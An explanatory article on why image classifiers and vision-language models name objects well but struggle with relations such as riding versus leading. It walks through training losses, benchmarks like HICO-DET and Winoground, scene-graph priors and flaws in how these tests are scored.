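# Why image classifiers recognise objects but miss the relations between them

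## What an image classifier learns and what a relation adds

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and names the things in it, such as "person" or "horse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on examples. They name objects well but are worse at identifying the relations between them, such as who is doing what to whom and where each object is relative to the others. The same weakness has appeared, to very different degrees, in object detectors, image search and chatbots that accept pictures.

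Three photographs might show the same person riding a horse, leading it by a rope, and standing next to it. The pictures are easy to tell apart, but the list of objects in each is the same: one person and one horse.

### Training on labels

Engineers train a classifier on labelled pictures. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010, became the standard benchmark. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that a label for a whole image records only whether a kind of object is present or absent. In the classification task, each photograph carries one of 1,000 labels. These labels come from ImageNet itself, a larger collection whose makers set out to cover most nouns in English, so they include no verbs or prepositions.

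The network turns each photograph into a probability for every label, and a formula called the loss measures the error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. After each batch of photographs, an algorithm shifts the network's settings slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

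Suppose the three photographs carry both labels, "person" and "horse". The loss on each is then −log p(person) − log p(horse). Both labels are correct for riding, for leading and for standing, so the loss approaches zero on all three pictures once the network is nearly certain of both. Features that describe the rider's posture in detail therefore lower the loss no further than features that only register a person somewhere and a horse somewhere. A trained classifier may still contain some trace of the relation. Riders hide part of a horse's back, and a network that copes with such pictures may pick up something about riding, although the loss doesn't depend on whether it keeps that information.

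Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the picture but never add any. If the task is only to say whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion, the answer holds at most one bit of information. By that reasoning, everything else in the picture, including what the lion is doing, can be lost before the last layer without making the answer less accurate.

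Adding labels such as "riding a horse" helps a classifier learn relations only if horses also occur under other labels. *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions* (Chao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier dataset, Stanford 40 Actions, in which "repairing a car" was the only category that involved a car, so a program that only recognises cars can label those pictures correctly. The paper's own dataset, HICO-DET, has 600 categories for 80 kinds of object, including both riding a horse and feeding one.

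### Triples, predicates and roles

Researchers usually write a relation as a triple of subject, predicate and object. The three horse photographs yield (person, riding, horse), (person, leading, horse) and (person, next to, horse). The predicate may be a verb, a spatial expression or a comparison such as "taller than". *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (Lu, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) treats predicting these triples as a task in its own right.

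More than one triple can be true of the same picture, which complicates scoring. Someone leading a horse is normally also next to it. Chao and colleagues observe that a person can ride and hold a bicycle at once, so their network scores each category separately instead of choosing only one.

Getting a triple right takes two abilities. Predicate recognition is telling which relation holds between two things, such as riding, leading or being next to. Role binding is telling which thing fills which role, such as who is riding whom. Role binding is very easy for a person riding a horse, since horses don't ride people, but it is most of the difficulty when one child pushes another, since either child could be the one pushing.

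Some tests measure the two abilities separately. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) gives a model an image with a true caption and a false one. In its "action replacement" test, the false caption has a different verb, so that a man smiles at a woman instead of shouting at her. In its "actant swap" test, the verb stays the same and the man and the woman change places. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tests predicate recognition, the ability needed to tell the three horse photographs apart. It covers 421 verbs, with contrasts such as a girl lying on grass and a girl sitting on grass.

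Many tests called "compositional" measure only role binding. The relation test in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) has 23,937 cases. In each, the model chooses between "X relation Y" and "Y relation X", such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions contain "eating", so recognising the act of eating doesn't help. Success on such a test also wouldn't show that a model can distinguish riding from leading. For the photograph of the person and horse standing together, the swap produces two captions with the same meaning.

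*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a broader set of 400 hand-made examples with the same property. Each example has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. The swap moves object words in 141 examples, relation words (a class that here includes adjectives and adverbs) in 233, and both in 26. Recognising what the individual words describe in an image is never enough to choose its caption, because both captions contain all of those words.

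*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) is the purest recent test of roles. Its 192 generated images show a person in red and a person in blue, one of whom pushes, carries or feeds the other. Since both participants are people, the model can't rely on general knowledge about who usually does what. The question also names the action ("Which person is pushing the other person?"), so a perfect score shows that the model found the agent, but not whether it would have recognised the pushing unprompted.

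### Four kinds of model

A classifier in the strict sense scores each label on a fixed list. One widely used design is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the picture into small square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. The network converts every patch into a list of numbers and adds further numbers that encode the patch's position. Successive layers then update each list using information from the others. A step called pooling merges the patches into a single list for the whole picture, called an embedding, and a last layer computes the label scores from it. In the Vision Transformer, an extra entry alongside the patches, the class token, gathers the information; other networks take an average. The best of these models chose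 the correct ImageNet label 88.55% of the time in 2020. A relation such as leading is spread over many patches (a hand, a rope, a halter, two bodies facing the same way), and the label scores can reflect it only if pooling preserves it.

An object detector identifies the objects in an image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Chao and colleagues note that standard detectors do not label the interactions between objects. A detector can locate a baseball bat in the right corner and a boy close to it, but it has no output for the boy swinging the bat. The positions of the boxes give some evidence about the interaction. A rider's box sits above the horse's and overlaps it, but leading a horse and standing beside it can produce the same two boxes in the same places. Detectors for human-object interactions therefore add a stage that takes a pair of boxes, together with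 the pixels inside them, and scores the possible predicates. Many early systems for answering questions about pictures also took detector regions as their input. This gives a model a short list of likely objects but may lose the wider scene, as Vo (2026) points out in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*.

A contrastive image-text model does not need a fixed list of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. CLIP has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text. It scores an image and a caption by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, training raises the similarity of the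 N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each candidate label and chooses the label whose caption scores highest.

With N at 32,768, as in CLIP's training, a batch contains more than a billion image-caption pairings, but few of them test whether the model has learned relations. The caption "a woman leading a horse" appears mostly alongside captions about kitchens, cars and birthday cakes, so the words "woman" and "horse" are nearly enough to match it to its image. The predicate would matter only if the batch also contained a caption about a woman riding a horse, and a random batch seldom does. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly argue that a model can do well in contrastive training without learning how the parts of a scene fit together.

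A generative vision-language model takes a picture as input and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a simple version, LLaVA, in which one matrix converts each patch feature from CLIP's image network into a list of numbers as long as those the language model uses for words. The language model receives these lists as extra "words" before the question. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger system of the same basic design, with an image encoder, a small network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one, and a language model of up to 235 billion parameters. Neither system has to represent the whole picture with a single embedding. The language model also processes the image and question together, so a user can ask whether the person is riding the horse or leading it.

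### How researchers look inside, and how they keep score

A wrong answer shows that a model failed, but not where. To find out, researchers often use a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio compare to a thermometer. They freeze the model, record its features at some layer for many pictures, and train a simple classifier that uses only a weighted sum of those features for each possible answer. For the horse example, they would collect many photographs of riding, leading and standing, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy well above one in three would show that the features contain information about the relation, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the features may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

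Models that score pictures or boxes are commonly evaluated by mean average precision (mAP). For the category "riding a horse", for example, the model scores every test photograph, and the evaluator sorts the photographs from the highest score to the lowest. At each photograph that does show riding, the evaluator calculates the share of photographs up to and including that rank that show it. If the riding photographs are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and their average is 0.87, or 87 on a scale of 100. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all categories. In HICO-DET, a detection counts as true only if the person's box and the object's box each match their hand-drawn box, which means that the area the two boxes share must exceed half of the area they cover together.

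A program can still score high by recognising objects alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test photographs contain a horse, and 50 of those show someone riding it. Ranking the photographs at random for "riding a horse" scores about 0.5 out of 100. A program that recognises only horses ranks the 100 horse photographs first, in arbitrary order, and scores about 50. Chao and colleagues therefore also report a "known object" setting, which scores each category only on images that contain its object. In that setting a random order already scores about 50, and recognising the horse does not raise the score. Lu and colleagues criticise mAP because it penalises a correct prediction, such as one person being taller than another, whenever the annotators did not record that relation.

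### Three candidate causes

Suppose a model names the person and the horse in the photograph of a person leading a horse, but reports that the person is riding. One possible cause is the training data. The 100 object types and 70 predicates of Lu and colleagues allow 100 × 70 × 100, or 700,000, triples, many of them absurd and many merely rare. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, show that even LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple". If the training data has people riding horses and people leading dogs but nobody leading a horse, then (person, leading, horse) is an unseen combination of familiar parts. A model may then rely on a co-occurrence prior, the tendency to guess the relation in which the objects usually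 appear. If this is the cause, errors should be concentrated in the rare triples and become less frequent when engineers add the missing pictures.

The model may also never represent the relation. Its features would then indicate a person and a horse but would not differ systematically between leading and standing, so no rewording of the question could recover the difference. A classifier trained on noun labels might well end up like this even after millions of pictures of riders, because its training error never depended on whether the person was riding.

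A model may also represent the relation but fail to use it. Abtahi and Maksud report a case that looks like this. Qwen3-VL-8B named the agent in 99.0% of their images and parsed the agent-first Japanese test sentences perfectly. But when it had to judge whether such a sentence matched the image, it was right 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A bias towards one of the two answers may account for part of the gap, as they acknowledge, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B hardly showed it.

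Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) stress in *Discarded or Unreachable?* that chance-level accuracy on a relation can mean either that the model lacks the relation or that it has the relation but doesn't use it, and that these cases need opposite repairs. A model that lacks the relation needs new information, while a model that has it needs a different way of reading the information already there. The answer can also depend on the layer, since patch features may hold a relation that the pooled embedding has lost. They measured whether this happens for left and right. The causes can also overlap. A network trained without images of led horses is unlikely to form a feature for leading one, so when a probe fails to find the relation inside the model, the cause may still be the training data.

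## Photographs labelled with actions: riding, playing and standing nearby

The oldest evidence on relations comes from ordinary photographs that people labelled with actions. A test using these photographs separates recognising the action from recognising the object only if the photographs without the action also contain the object. Some well-known tests meet this condition, but on the others a classifier can score well by recognising the object alone.

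### Playing an instrument or only holding it

For their test in *Grouplet* (2010), Yao and Li collected web photographs of people with seven musical instruments: bassoon, erhu (a Chinese two-stringed fiddle), flute, French horn, guitar, saxophone and violin. For each instrument, about 150 photographs show someone playing it and about 150 show someone holding it without playing. Both groups contain the same instrument, so recognising it doesn't help to tell them apart.

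Their program predates the neural networks described above. It summarises each small patch of a picture by the directions of its edges, then matches the summary to the nearest of 250 standard patterns. The paper is named after the grouplet, a feature made up of several such patterns at particular positions relative to the person's face. A grouplet for flute playing might combine the pattern of a hand on one side of the face with the pattern of a tube at the mouth.

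To measure how strongly a grouplet appears in a picture, the program looks for each of the grouplet's patterns near its expected position and gives less weight to matches further away. The whole grouplet is only as strong as its weakest pattern, so it doesn't register if even one is missing. A violin hanging from someone's hand still produces violin patterns, but not under the chin.

There are far too many possible grouplets to try them all, so the program starts with single patterns that are strong in the training pictures of one class. It builds larger grouplets only from smaller ones that are also strong in those pictures, then discards any that are strong in another class too. Most of the remaining grouplets had one to three patterns, and larger ones did not improve accuracy.

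Yao and Li cropped every photograph to the upper body and scaled it so that all faces were the same size. They trained one classifier per instrument on 100 photographs of playing and 100 of holding, and tested it on 200 others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The grouplets, combined with a standard classifier called a support vector machine, scored from 75.5% for the guitar to 90.5% for the flute, and averaged 80.9%.

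A simpler method that counts the patterns and ignores their positions averaged 72.4% on the same task. Arrangement added roughly nine points, so most of the improvement over guessing did not depend on it, perhaps because an instrument in playing position fills more of an upper-body crop. For the guitar, a rival method scored 81.0%, better than the grouplets. Yao and Li explain that a guitar being played nearly always fills the same large region of the crop, which makes it easy to locate.

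The cropping also made the task easier. On the original, cluttered photographs, where the program had to find the players and name their instruments, it scored 45.7% (the area under a curve of precision against recall, with a maximum of 100%). Recognising the objects was still hard in 2010 too. Even on cropped pictures of people playing, the program named the right instrument only 65.7% of the time, where guessing would give 14%.

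### One detector for each phrase

A program can look for a person and a horse separately and then work out the relation between them, or it can look for "person riding horse" as though that were a single object. Sadeghi and Farhadi compared the two approaches in *Recognition Using Visual Phrases* (2011). They called combinations like "person riding horse" visual phrases and chose 17 of them, including "dog lying on sofa" and "person drinking from bottle".

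Sadeghi and Farhadi trained a deformable part model, a leading type of object detector at the time, for each phrase. This model has a template for the whole thing and smaller templates for its parts, which can shift a little. Each phrase detector was trained on at most 50 photographs, while the competing program used detectors for separate objects that had been trained on thousands. Where a person detection and a horse detection overlapped, the competing program drew one box around both and computed a score from the two confidences. Sadeghi and Farhadi tried several formulas for that score and kept whichever did best on the test photographs, which gave the competing program an unfair advantage.

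The phrase detectors usually won anyway. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Phrase | Phrase detector | Combined object detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Person riding horse | 0.787 | 0.262 |
| Person next to horse | 0.351 | 0.287 |
| Person riding bicycle | 0.669 | 0.188 |
| Person next to bicycle | 0.466 | 0.252 |
| Person next to car | 0.443 | 0.340 |
| Bicycle next to car | 0.448 | 0.461 |

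The gain was about 0.5 for each of the riding phrases and averaged 0.09 for the four "next to" phrases.

A person riding a horse sits on top of it, and the horse often hides one of the rider's legs. Sadeghi and Farhadi point out that people on horseback take few postures, and so do horses with riders. One template with slightly movable parts therefore fits most photographs of riding. It also works better than separate detectors, which must find a person with one leg hidden and a horse with part of its back covered.

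A person standing next to a horse may be at its head or flank, touching it or two metres away, and facing in any direction. Photographs of this kind have little in common except that a person and a horse are both present and fairly close together, so a template for the pair adds little to separate templates for the person and the horse.

These scores measure how easily each arrangement can be distinguished from unrelated scenes, not whether a detector can tell riding from standing nearby. Sadeghi and Farhadi tested each detector on about 50 photographs that showed its phrase and about 150 chosen to contain none of the objects in the phrase. The riding detector was therefore never tested on a photograph of a person standing beside a horse. It could have labelled every such picture as riding and still scored 0.787.

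### HICO and the known-object test

*HICO* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger test in which many of the wrong answers do contain the object. It is the forerunner of HICO-DET, and its labels apply to whole photographs instead of boxes.

Its categories are pairs of a verb and an object. The team started from 80 common objects, collected verbs for each from image captions and a large collection of word sequences, and merged verbs with the same meaning, such as "repair" and "fix". They also dropped vague verbs such as "use", which left 520 pairs. They then added a "no interaction" category for each object, to cover images where a person is near the object but isn't doing anything with it. This brought the total to 600. Objects have 6.5 actions on average, not counting "no interaction".

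The 47,774 photographs came mostly from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Paid workers first confirmed that a photograph contained both a person and the object. They then judged whether the two interacted and, if so, answered yes or no for every action on the object's list. Up to three workers answered each question, and in 9.77% of cases they disagreed, which made the label "uncertain".

HICO already had the known-object test described above, which ranks only photographs of the right object. It also leaves out those with uncertain labels. The default test adds all the test photographs gathered for the other 79 objects and treats every one of them as a wrong answer. The mAP scores in the two tests were very different:

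| Method | Default test | Known-object test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.57 | 33.37 |
| Fisher vectors (an older image classifier) | 4.21 | 37.74 |
| Random forest (an older action classifier) | 7.30 | 38.15 |
| Network given only maps of objects and body parts | 4.90 | 39.05 |
| ImageNet network | 18.58 | 48.22 |
| ImageNet network, further trained on objects | 19.38 | 47.42 |
| ImageNet network, further trained on verbs | 17.65 | 49.07 |

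The ImageNet network had learned to name objects. The researchers left its features unchanged and trained a simple classifier on them for each category, much like a linear probe. These classifiers scored 33 times as high as guessing in the default test but 1.4 times as high in the known-object test.

A program that finds objects perfectly but guesses the action, like the horse-only program in the earlier example, would score 33.37 in the default test too, provided that no photograph gathered for one object contains another. The network scored far lower, at 18.58, so a model could match it without being able to recognise any action.

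In the known-object test, the network beat guessing by 14.85 points, so it had some ability to recognise actions. Ranking by action instead of guessing multiplied the score by 48.22/33.37, or about 1.45. If it had the same effect in the default test, the same network with guessed actions would have scored 18.58/1.45, or about 12.9. On that assumption, about two thirds of the 18 points above chance came from finding the object and one third from recognising the action. These fractions are only a rough guide, because average precision doesn't divide up so neatly.

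When Chao and colleagues added the output of a separate object classifier, the default score rose from 18.58 to 20.95, but the known-object score fell from 48.22 to 46.59. When they instead added a verb classifier, which had learned "riding" from every kind of thing that people ride, the default score barely changed (18.64), but the known-object score rose to 51.52. Judging by the default score alone, recognising verbs would seem to make almost no difference.

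They judged that recognising the interaction was "still largely unsolved". In their example, the ImageNet network had an average precision of 62.4 for the category "feeding a giraffe" in the default test. The network could not distinguish feeding a giraffe from kissing one.

The network with maps as input received no pixels from the photograph, only 106 maps of where other programs had detected the 80 kinds of object and 26 body parts. It did worse than the random forest in the default test and slightly better in the known-object test. Chao and colleagues took this as a sign that the positions of person and object help to identify the action. The margin was less than one point, but their next dataset allowed a more direct test.

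### HICO-DET and the map of two boxes

A label for a whole photograph doesn't record who is riding, so a model can get credit for "riding a horse" in a picture of a crowd without connecting any particular person to any particular horse. In HICO-DET, which Chao and colleagues presented in 2018, the correct answer is a pair of boxes with an action. For every action already recorded in HICO, workers drew a box around each person taking part and each object involved, then linked the people to their objects. This produced 151,276 linked pairs in HICO's 600 categories.

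"No interaction" is the closest that HICO-DET comes to "standing next to". It accounts for 80 of the 600 categories, and so for 13% of the average score. It has two weaknesses as a test of proximity. First, it doesn't distinguish a person leaning towards a bicycle from one walking past. Second, HICO's workers gave the label only to photographs in which nobody was interacting with the object, so under their procedure a bystander in a photograph of a rider does not receive it. A detector that correctly reports that the bystander isn't interacting with the bicycle would lose credit.

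Chao and colleagues also built a detector for the new task. Ordinary object detectors first propose boxes around up to ten people and ten objects of the relevant kind, which makes up to 100 pairs per photograph. Three networks then score each pair, and the program adds up their scores. One network receives the pixels inside the person's box, another receives the pixels inside the object's box, and the third receives only a map of where the two boxes are.

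The map consists of two images, or channels, of the same size. The first has the value 1 at every point inside the person's box and 0 everywhere else, and the second does the same for the object's box. The program crops both channels to the smallest rectangle that encloses the two boxes, so that a rider on the left of a photograph produces the same map as one on the right. It then scales them to a fixed size. For someone riding a bicycle, the 1s lie in the upper middle of the person's channel and the lower middle of the bicycle's.

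A network can learn from these maps that a person is probably sitting on a chair that is below them and carrying one that is higher up. It can't use the maps to distinguish leading a horse from standing beside it when both produce the same boxes.

Adding the map raised the detector's score from 5.73 to 7.30 mAP in the default test and from 8.46 to 10.37 in the known-object test. Replacing the map with an arrow from the centre of the person's box to the centre of the object's box gave smaller gains, which suggests that the sizes and shapes of the boxes matter as well as their direction from each other. The best scores, 7.81 and 10.41, came when the program also took the object detectors' confidence into account.

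Chao and colleagues also scored the three networks separately. In the default test, the object's pixels alone scored 2.11, the person's pixels 0.70 and the map 0.30. In the known-object test, the map scored highest, at 3.21, against 3.09 for the object's pixels and 2.44 for the person's. The map's lead over the object's pixels was tiny, but the map had ranked last in the default test. HICO had shown the same pattern, with information about the object dominating only when the test rewards finding the object.

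These scores are low partly because many labelled pairs never reached the networks that classified the action. In the training photographs, the ten best detections of people and objects covered only 46.75% of the labelled pairs, averaged over categories. The scores also can't be compared with HICO's. Random guessing scores 0.19 in HICO-DET's known-object test, compared with 33.37 in HICO's, because a correct answer in HICO-DET also needs accurate boxes around both the person and the object.

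### Supervised scores in 2026

Detectors trained on HICO-DET's own labels now score about six times as high as the first one. In the comparison in *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the detector from *LINK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best overall default score, 49.06. It learns by contrasting correct pairs with subtly different wrong ones. Its known-object score is 51.34, the same as that of UniHOI, another 2026 system, which scores 48.16 in the default test.

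Other recent detectors are a few points behind. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (Sun, Liao and Ding, 2026) reports 45.05 in the default test. *HOIBlender* (Chen and Yanai, 2026) reports 44.49 in the default test and 47.45 in the known-object test.

Scores on the two tests have moved closer together. In 2018 the best default score was 75% of the known-object score, and for LINK it is 96%. Photographs without the object now lower a good detector's score very little, so LINK loses nearly all its points on photographs that contain the object. It may choose the wrong action, attach the right action to the wrong person, draw a poor box, or give a correct answer that the annotators left out. The overall score combines all of these, so 51.34 does not mean that the detector gets half of all actions wrong.

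Much of the improvement seems to come from what models learn before they are trained on HICO-DET. HOIBlender uses features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text. When Chen and Yanai removed the part of their detector that specialises in verbs, the default score fell only from 44.49 to 43.92. When they also removed BLIP-2, it fell to 34.26, and the loss was even larger on categories with few training examples. Object labels and box positions evidently leave out much that helps in recognising an action, and pretraining on images with text supplies some of it.

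### Missing labels and chosen photographs

Lei, Wang and Tan (2025), in *CrossHOI-Bench*, checked 200 random HICO-DET test photographs by hand. They found that annotators had missed people or objects in 58 photographs (29%) and had left out some of the actions for a labelled person-object pair in 49 (24.5%). For example, one photograph has the label "cut cake" but not "cut with knife".

The HICO paper describes its labelling as exhaustive, but the procedure was exhaustive for one object at a time. Only 1.09% of the photographs have labels for more than one object. A photograph collected for its cake will usually have no labels for the knife, even if the knife is in plain view.

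They knew that this could distort the default test, which counts every photograph gathered for another object as a wrong answer. They checked ten categories, found that 0.3% of those supposed wrong answers were right, and considered the risk acceptable. But with 9,658 test photographs, 0.3% is nearly 30 per category, while the average category has only about 34 photographs with the correct label. If the ten categories were typical, the default test contains almost as many unlabelled true cases as labelled ones. This also means that a perfect object finder with guessed actions would score somewhat below 33.37. The known-object test avoids this problem because workers had gone through the full list of actions for the object.

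Some photographs have no single correct action label. Of the 200 that Lei and colleagues examined, 12 showed a movement that could be either of two actions, such as catching or throwing a frisbee. Another 29 did not show enough to identify the action. For instance, a person looking at a giraffe may be inspecting it, but a viewer can't tell from the picture.

Several labels can also apply to the same photograph. HICO has 1,511 photographs of people straddling a bicycle, 1,460 of riding one, 1,392 of holding one and 1,197 of sitting on one, and a typical cyclist is doing all four. Because the evaluation scores each category separately, a model that treats these four as one action scores only slightly lower. Distinguishing riding a bicycle from walking one is a better test, but HICO has only 187 photographs of people walking a bicycle.

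These counts partly reflect what people choose to photograph and upload. In their first search for bicycles, Chao and colleagues retrieved 2,645 photographs from Flickr, of which 1,276 contained both a person and a bicycle. Someone was riding in 763 of those (60%), and only 65 (5%) showed no interaction, although people often walk past parked bicycles. A program that answered "riding" whenever it detected both would have been right about 60% of the time. The team then searched specifically for the uncommon categories, which raised the number without interaction to 149 in a second batch of similar size.

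A co-occurrence prior learned from the training photographs also works well on the test photographs because the two sets have nearly the same mix of categories. Lei and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.088 between the two mixes, where zero means identical distributions. It rose to 0.629 when they removed the simplest and most repetitive scenes from the test set. They also found that 60.2% of the test photographs show one person with one object. Only 7.5% show several people doing different things, so a detector seldom has to identify which of two people is the rider.

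## Combinations missing from the training data

A co-occurrence prior helps little when a test photograph shows a triple that is absent from the training data. Every dataset lacks most triples, because the number of possible triples grows much faster than the number of pictures people can collect and label.

### Counting the triples

The dataset of Lu and colleagues has 5,000 images with 37,993 labelled relations. It contains only 6,672 different triples, less than 1% of the 700,000 that its 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates allow. These triples have 5.7 examples each on average, but a few account for many of the examples and most have very few. Adding more kinds of object makes the shortage worse, since doubling them to 200 would raise the number of possible triples to 2.8 million.

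Lu and colleagues used 4,000 of the images for training and 1,000 for testing. The test images contain 1,877 relations that never occur in the training set, such as an elephant standing on a street. Peyre, Laptev and colleagues (2017) point out in *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* that some of these unseen combinations are rare in the world, such as a laptop on a stove, but that most, such as a van to the left of a car, are only infrequent in the training set or lack a label there. The training photographs may well show vans to the left of cars, but a program that learns from labels can't learn this relation from photographs where it isn't labelled.

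Uselis and colleagues found the gaps in the much larger LAION-400M by making a table of nouns against adjectives and marking the pairs that occur together. Most of the cells in the part they enlarge are empty, although the words are common. Their small example pairs "seat", "apple", "bed" and "cheese" with "tiny", "liquid", "melted" and "electric". Some of these combinations, such as "electric cheese", are implausible, but others, such as "tiny seat", describe ordinary things.

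Describing a relation between two objects takes at least three words, so captions cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. These words form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion sets of three. A caption with ten such words contains 120 sets of three, so 400 million captions of that length would cover only 48 billion sets, less than 3% of the total, even if no set occurred twice. Most of the possible sets are nonsense, but the calculation shows why collecting more captions can't cover every combination.

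Many captions also name no action. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, ran a grammar-parsing program over about 1.3 billion captions from a larger LAION collection and found a subject, a verb and an object in only 10% of them. The caption "homes with wrap around porches", for example, names objects but no action.

### Assembling a triple from its parts

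Sadeghi and Farhadi's method needs a separate detector for each triple, and most triples have too few photographs to train one. Lu and colleagues instead built a model that learns objects and predicates separately and then combines them. It can then learn "riding" from photographs of horses, bicycles and motorcycles together, and 170 classifiers can cover all 700,000 triples.

The model scores a triple such as (person, riding, horse) in three steps. First, an object detector proposes boxes, and a neural network gives each box a probability for each of the 100 kinds of object. Second, another network takes the pixels in the smallest rectangle around both boxes and produces a score for each of the 70 predicates. The visual score V is a product:

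V = P(person in box 1) × score(riding) × P(horse in box 2)

The third step uses only the words. A program called word2vec, trained on text, converts each word to 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning. The model joins the numbers for "person" and "horse" into one list of 600. It then computes a weighted sum, with a different set of weights for each predicate:

f = w(riding) · [person, horse] + b(riding)

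Two rules determine the weights w and the constant b during training. A triple that occurs more often in the training set should have a higher f, and triples made of similar words should have similar values of f. Because the numbers for "elephant" are close to those for "horse", (person, riding, elephant) gets a fairly high f even if the training set has few or no examples of it. The model multiplies V by f and chooses the triple with the highest result.

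Lu and colleagues tested the predicate separately from the objects by giving the model the correct boxes and object names and having it name one predicate for each pair. The score is recall, the percentage of labelled relations that the model's answers include. Random guessing among the 70 predicates would score about 1.4%.

| Version of the model | All test triples | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
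| Visual part alone | 7.11 | 3.52 |
| Language part alone, frequency rule only | 18.22 | 5.09 |
| Both parts, frequency rule only | 35.20 | 6.11 |
| Both parts, both rules | 47.87 | 8.45 |

The language part never uses the picture, yet it scored more than twice as high as the visual part. According to Lu and colleagues, it simply returned the most common predicate. The score reflects the test as much as the model, because a program can do well without using the photograph when one answer is so often right.

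The two parts together scored more than the sum of their separate scores, so the pixels contributed. The similarity rule also raised recall on unseen combinations by more than a third, but the full model found only about one in twelve of them.

People did far better, with a recall of 98.1%. Lu and colleagues showed paid workers 1,000 random pairs of objects from the dataset and asked which of the 70 predicates were correct. The comparison slightly favours the workers because they could accept several predicates for a pair. A model that answers "next to" for someone pushing a bicycle is right about the picture but misses the label "push". But this can't account for most of a 50-point gap.

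The missing triples do not explain all of the model's failure on unseen combinations either. *Explanation-based Weakly-supervised Learning of Visual Relations with Graph Networks* (2020) reports that a program by Peyre and colleagues, trained on the same images with the same triples missing, found 21.6% of the unseen relations.

Their program also has one classifier per predicate, shared by all objects, but it describes the arrangement of the two boxes in much more detail. It computes six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances between the boxes, their relative size, their overlap, and the proportions of each box. It then compares these with 400 typical arrangements learned from the training pairs. A person standing on a surfboard and a person carrying one match different arrangements. "Next to" can match two arrangements, since the other object may be on the left or the right. This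 more detailed description more than doubled recall without any new training examples.

Peyre and colleagues also collected a test set called UnRel, for "unusual relations". It has about 1,000 images of 76 rare triples, such as a person riding a dog or standing on top of a traffic light. The words all come from the vocabulary of Lu and colleagues' dataset, so a program trained on that dataset has had examples of "hold" and "plane" but none of a person holding a plane. The team checked every image for all 76 triples, which avoids the problem of missing labels.

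In UnRel, guessing the usual relation for a pair of objects gives the wrong answer. The program had a mean average precision of 62.6 in the easiest version of the test and 9.9 in the hardest. These scores don't measure how much rarity lowers precision, because UnRel has no matching set of common combinations of objects and relations.

### Guessing the relation from the objects

Work on scene graphs shows how well a model can predict relations from co-occurrence alone. A scene graph represents the objects in a picture as points and the relations between them as labelled arrows. The standard dataset is Visual Genome, which has about 100,000 images with hand-made scene graphs.

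*Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well the names of two objects predict the predicate between them in these graphs. The most frequent predicate for a pair of objects was correct 70% of the time, and one of the five most frequent was correct 97% of the time. Knowing the predicate, such as "on", does little to help predict the objects.

Much of this predictability comes from the relations the annotators chose to record. About 91% are positions ("behind") or possessions and parts ("has", "wearing"). An elephant, for example, has a trunk in every photograph. Only 8.7% describe activities, and "using" and "holding" make up a third of those. The 70% therefore shows how easy the test is to guess, but activities such as riding and leading may be harder.

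Zellers and colleagues turned the observation into a program. It detects the objects, looks up the pair in a table of training counts and returns the most frequent predicate, without using the pixels to choose it. With the correct boxes and names supplied, the table's recall was 64.1 and their best neural network's was 67.1. When the programs also had to find the objects, a version of the table limited to overlapping boxes scored 30.1 and the network scored 30.3. The table also outscored other researchers' earlier neural networks.

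These recall figures count every labelled relation equally, so the few most common predicates dominate them. In *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) instead used mean recall, the average of the recall for each of the 50 predicates. By that measure, with the correct boxes and names supplied, the table scored 16.0 and Zellers and colleagues' network, which had led slightly on ordinary recall, scored 15.3. Earlier systems had a recall of zero for predicates such as "parked on" and predicted "on" instead.

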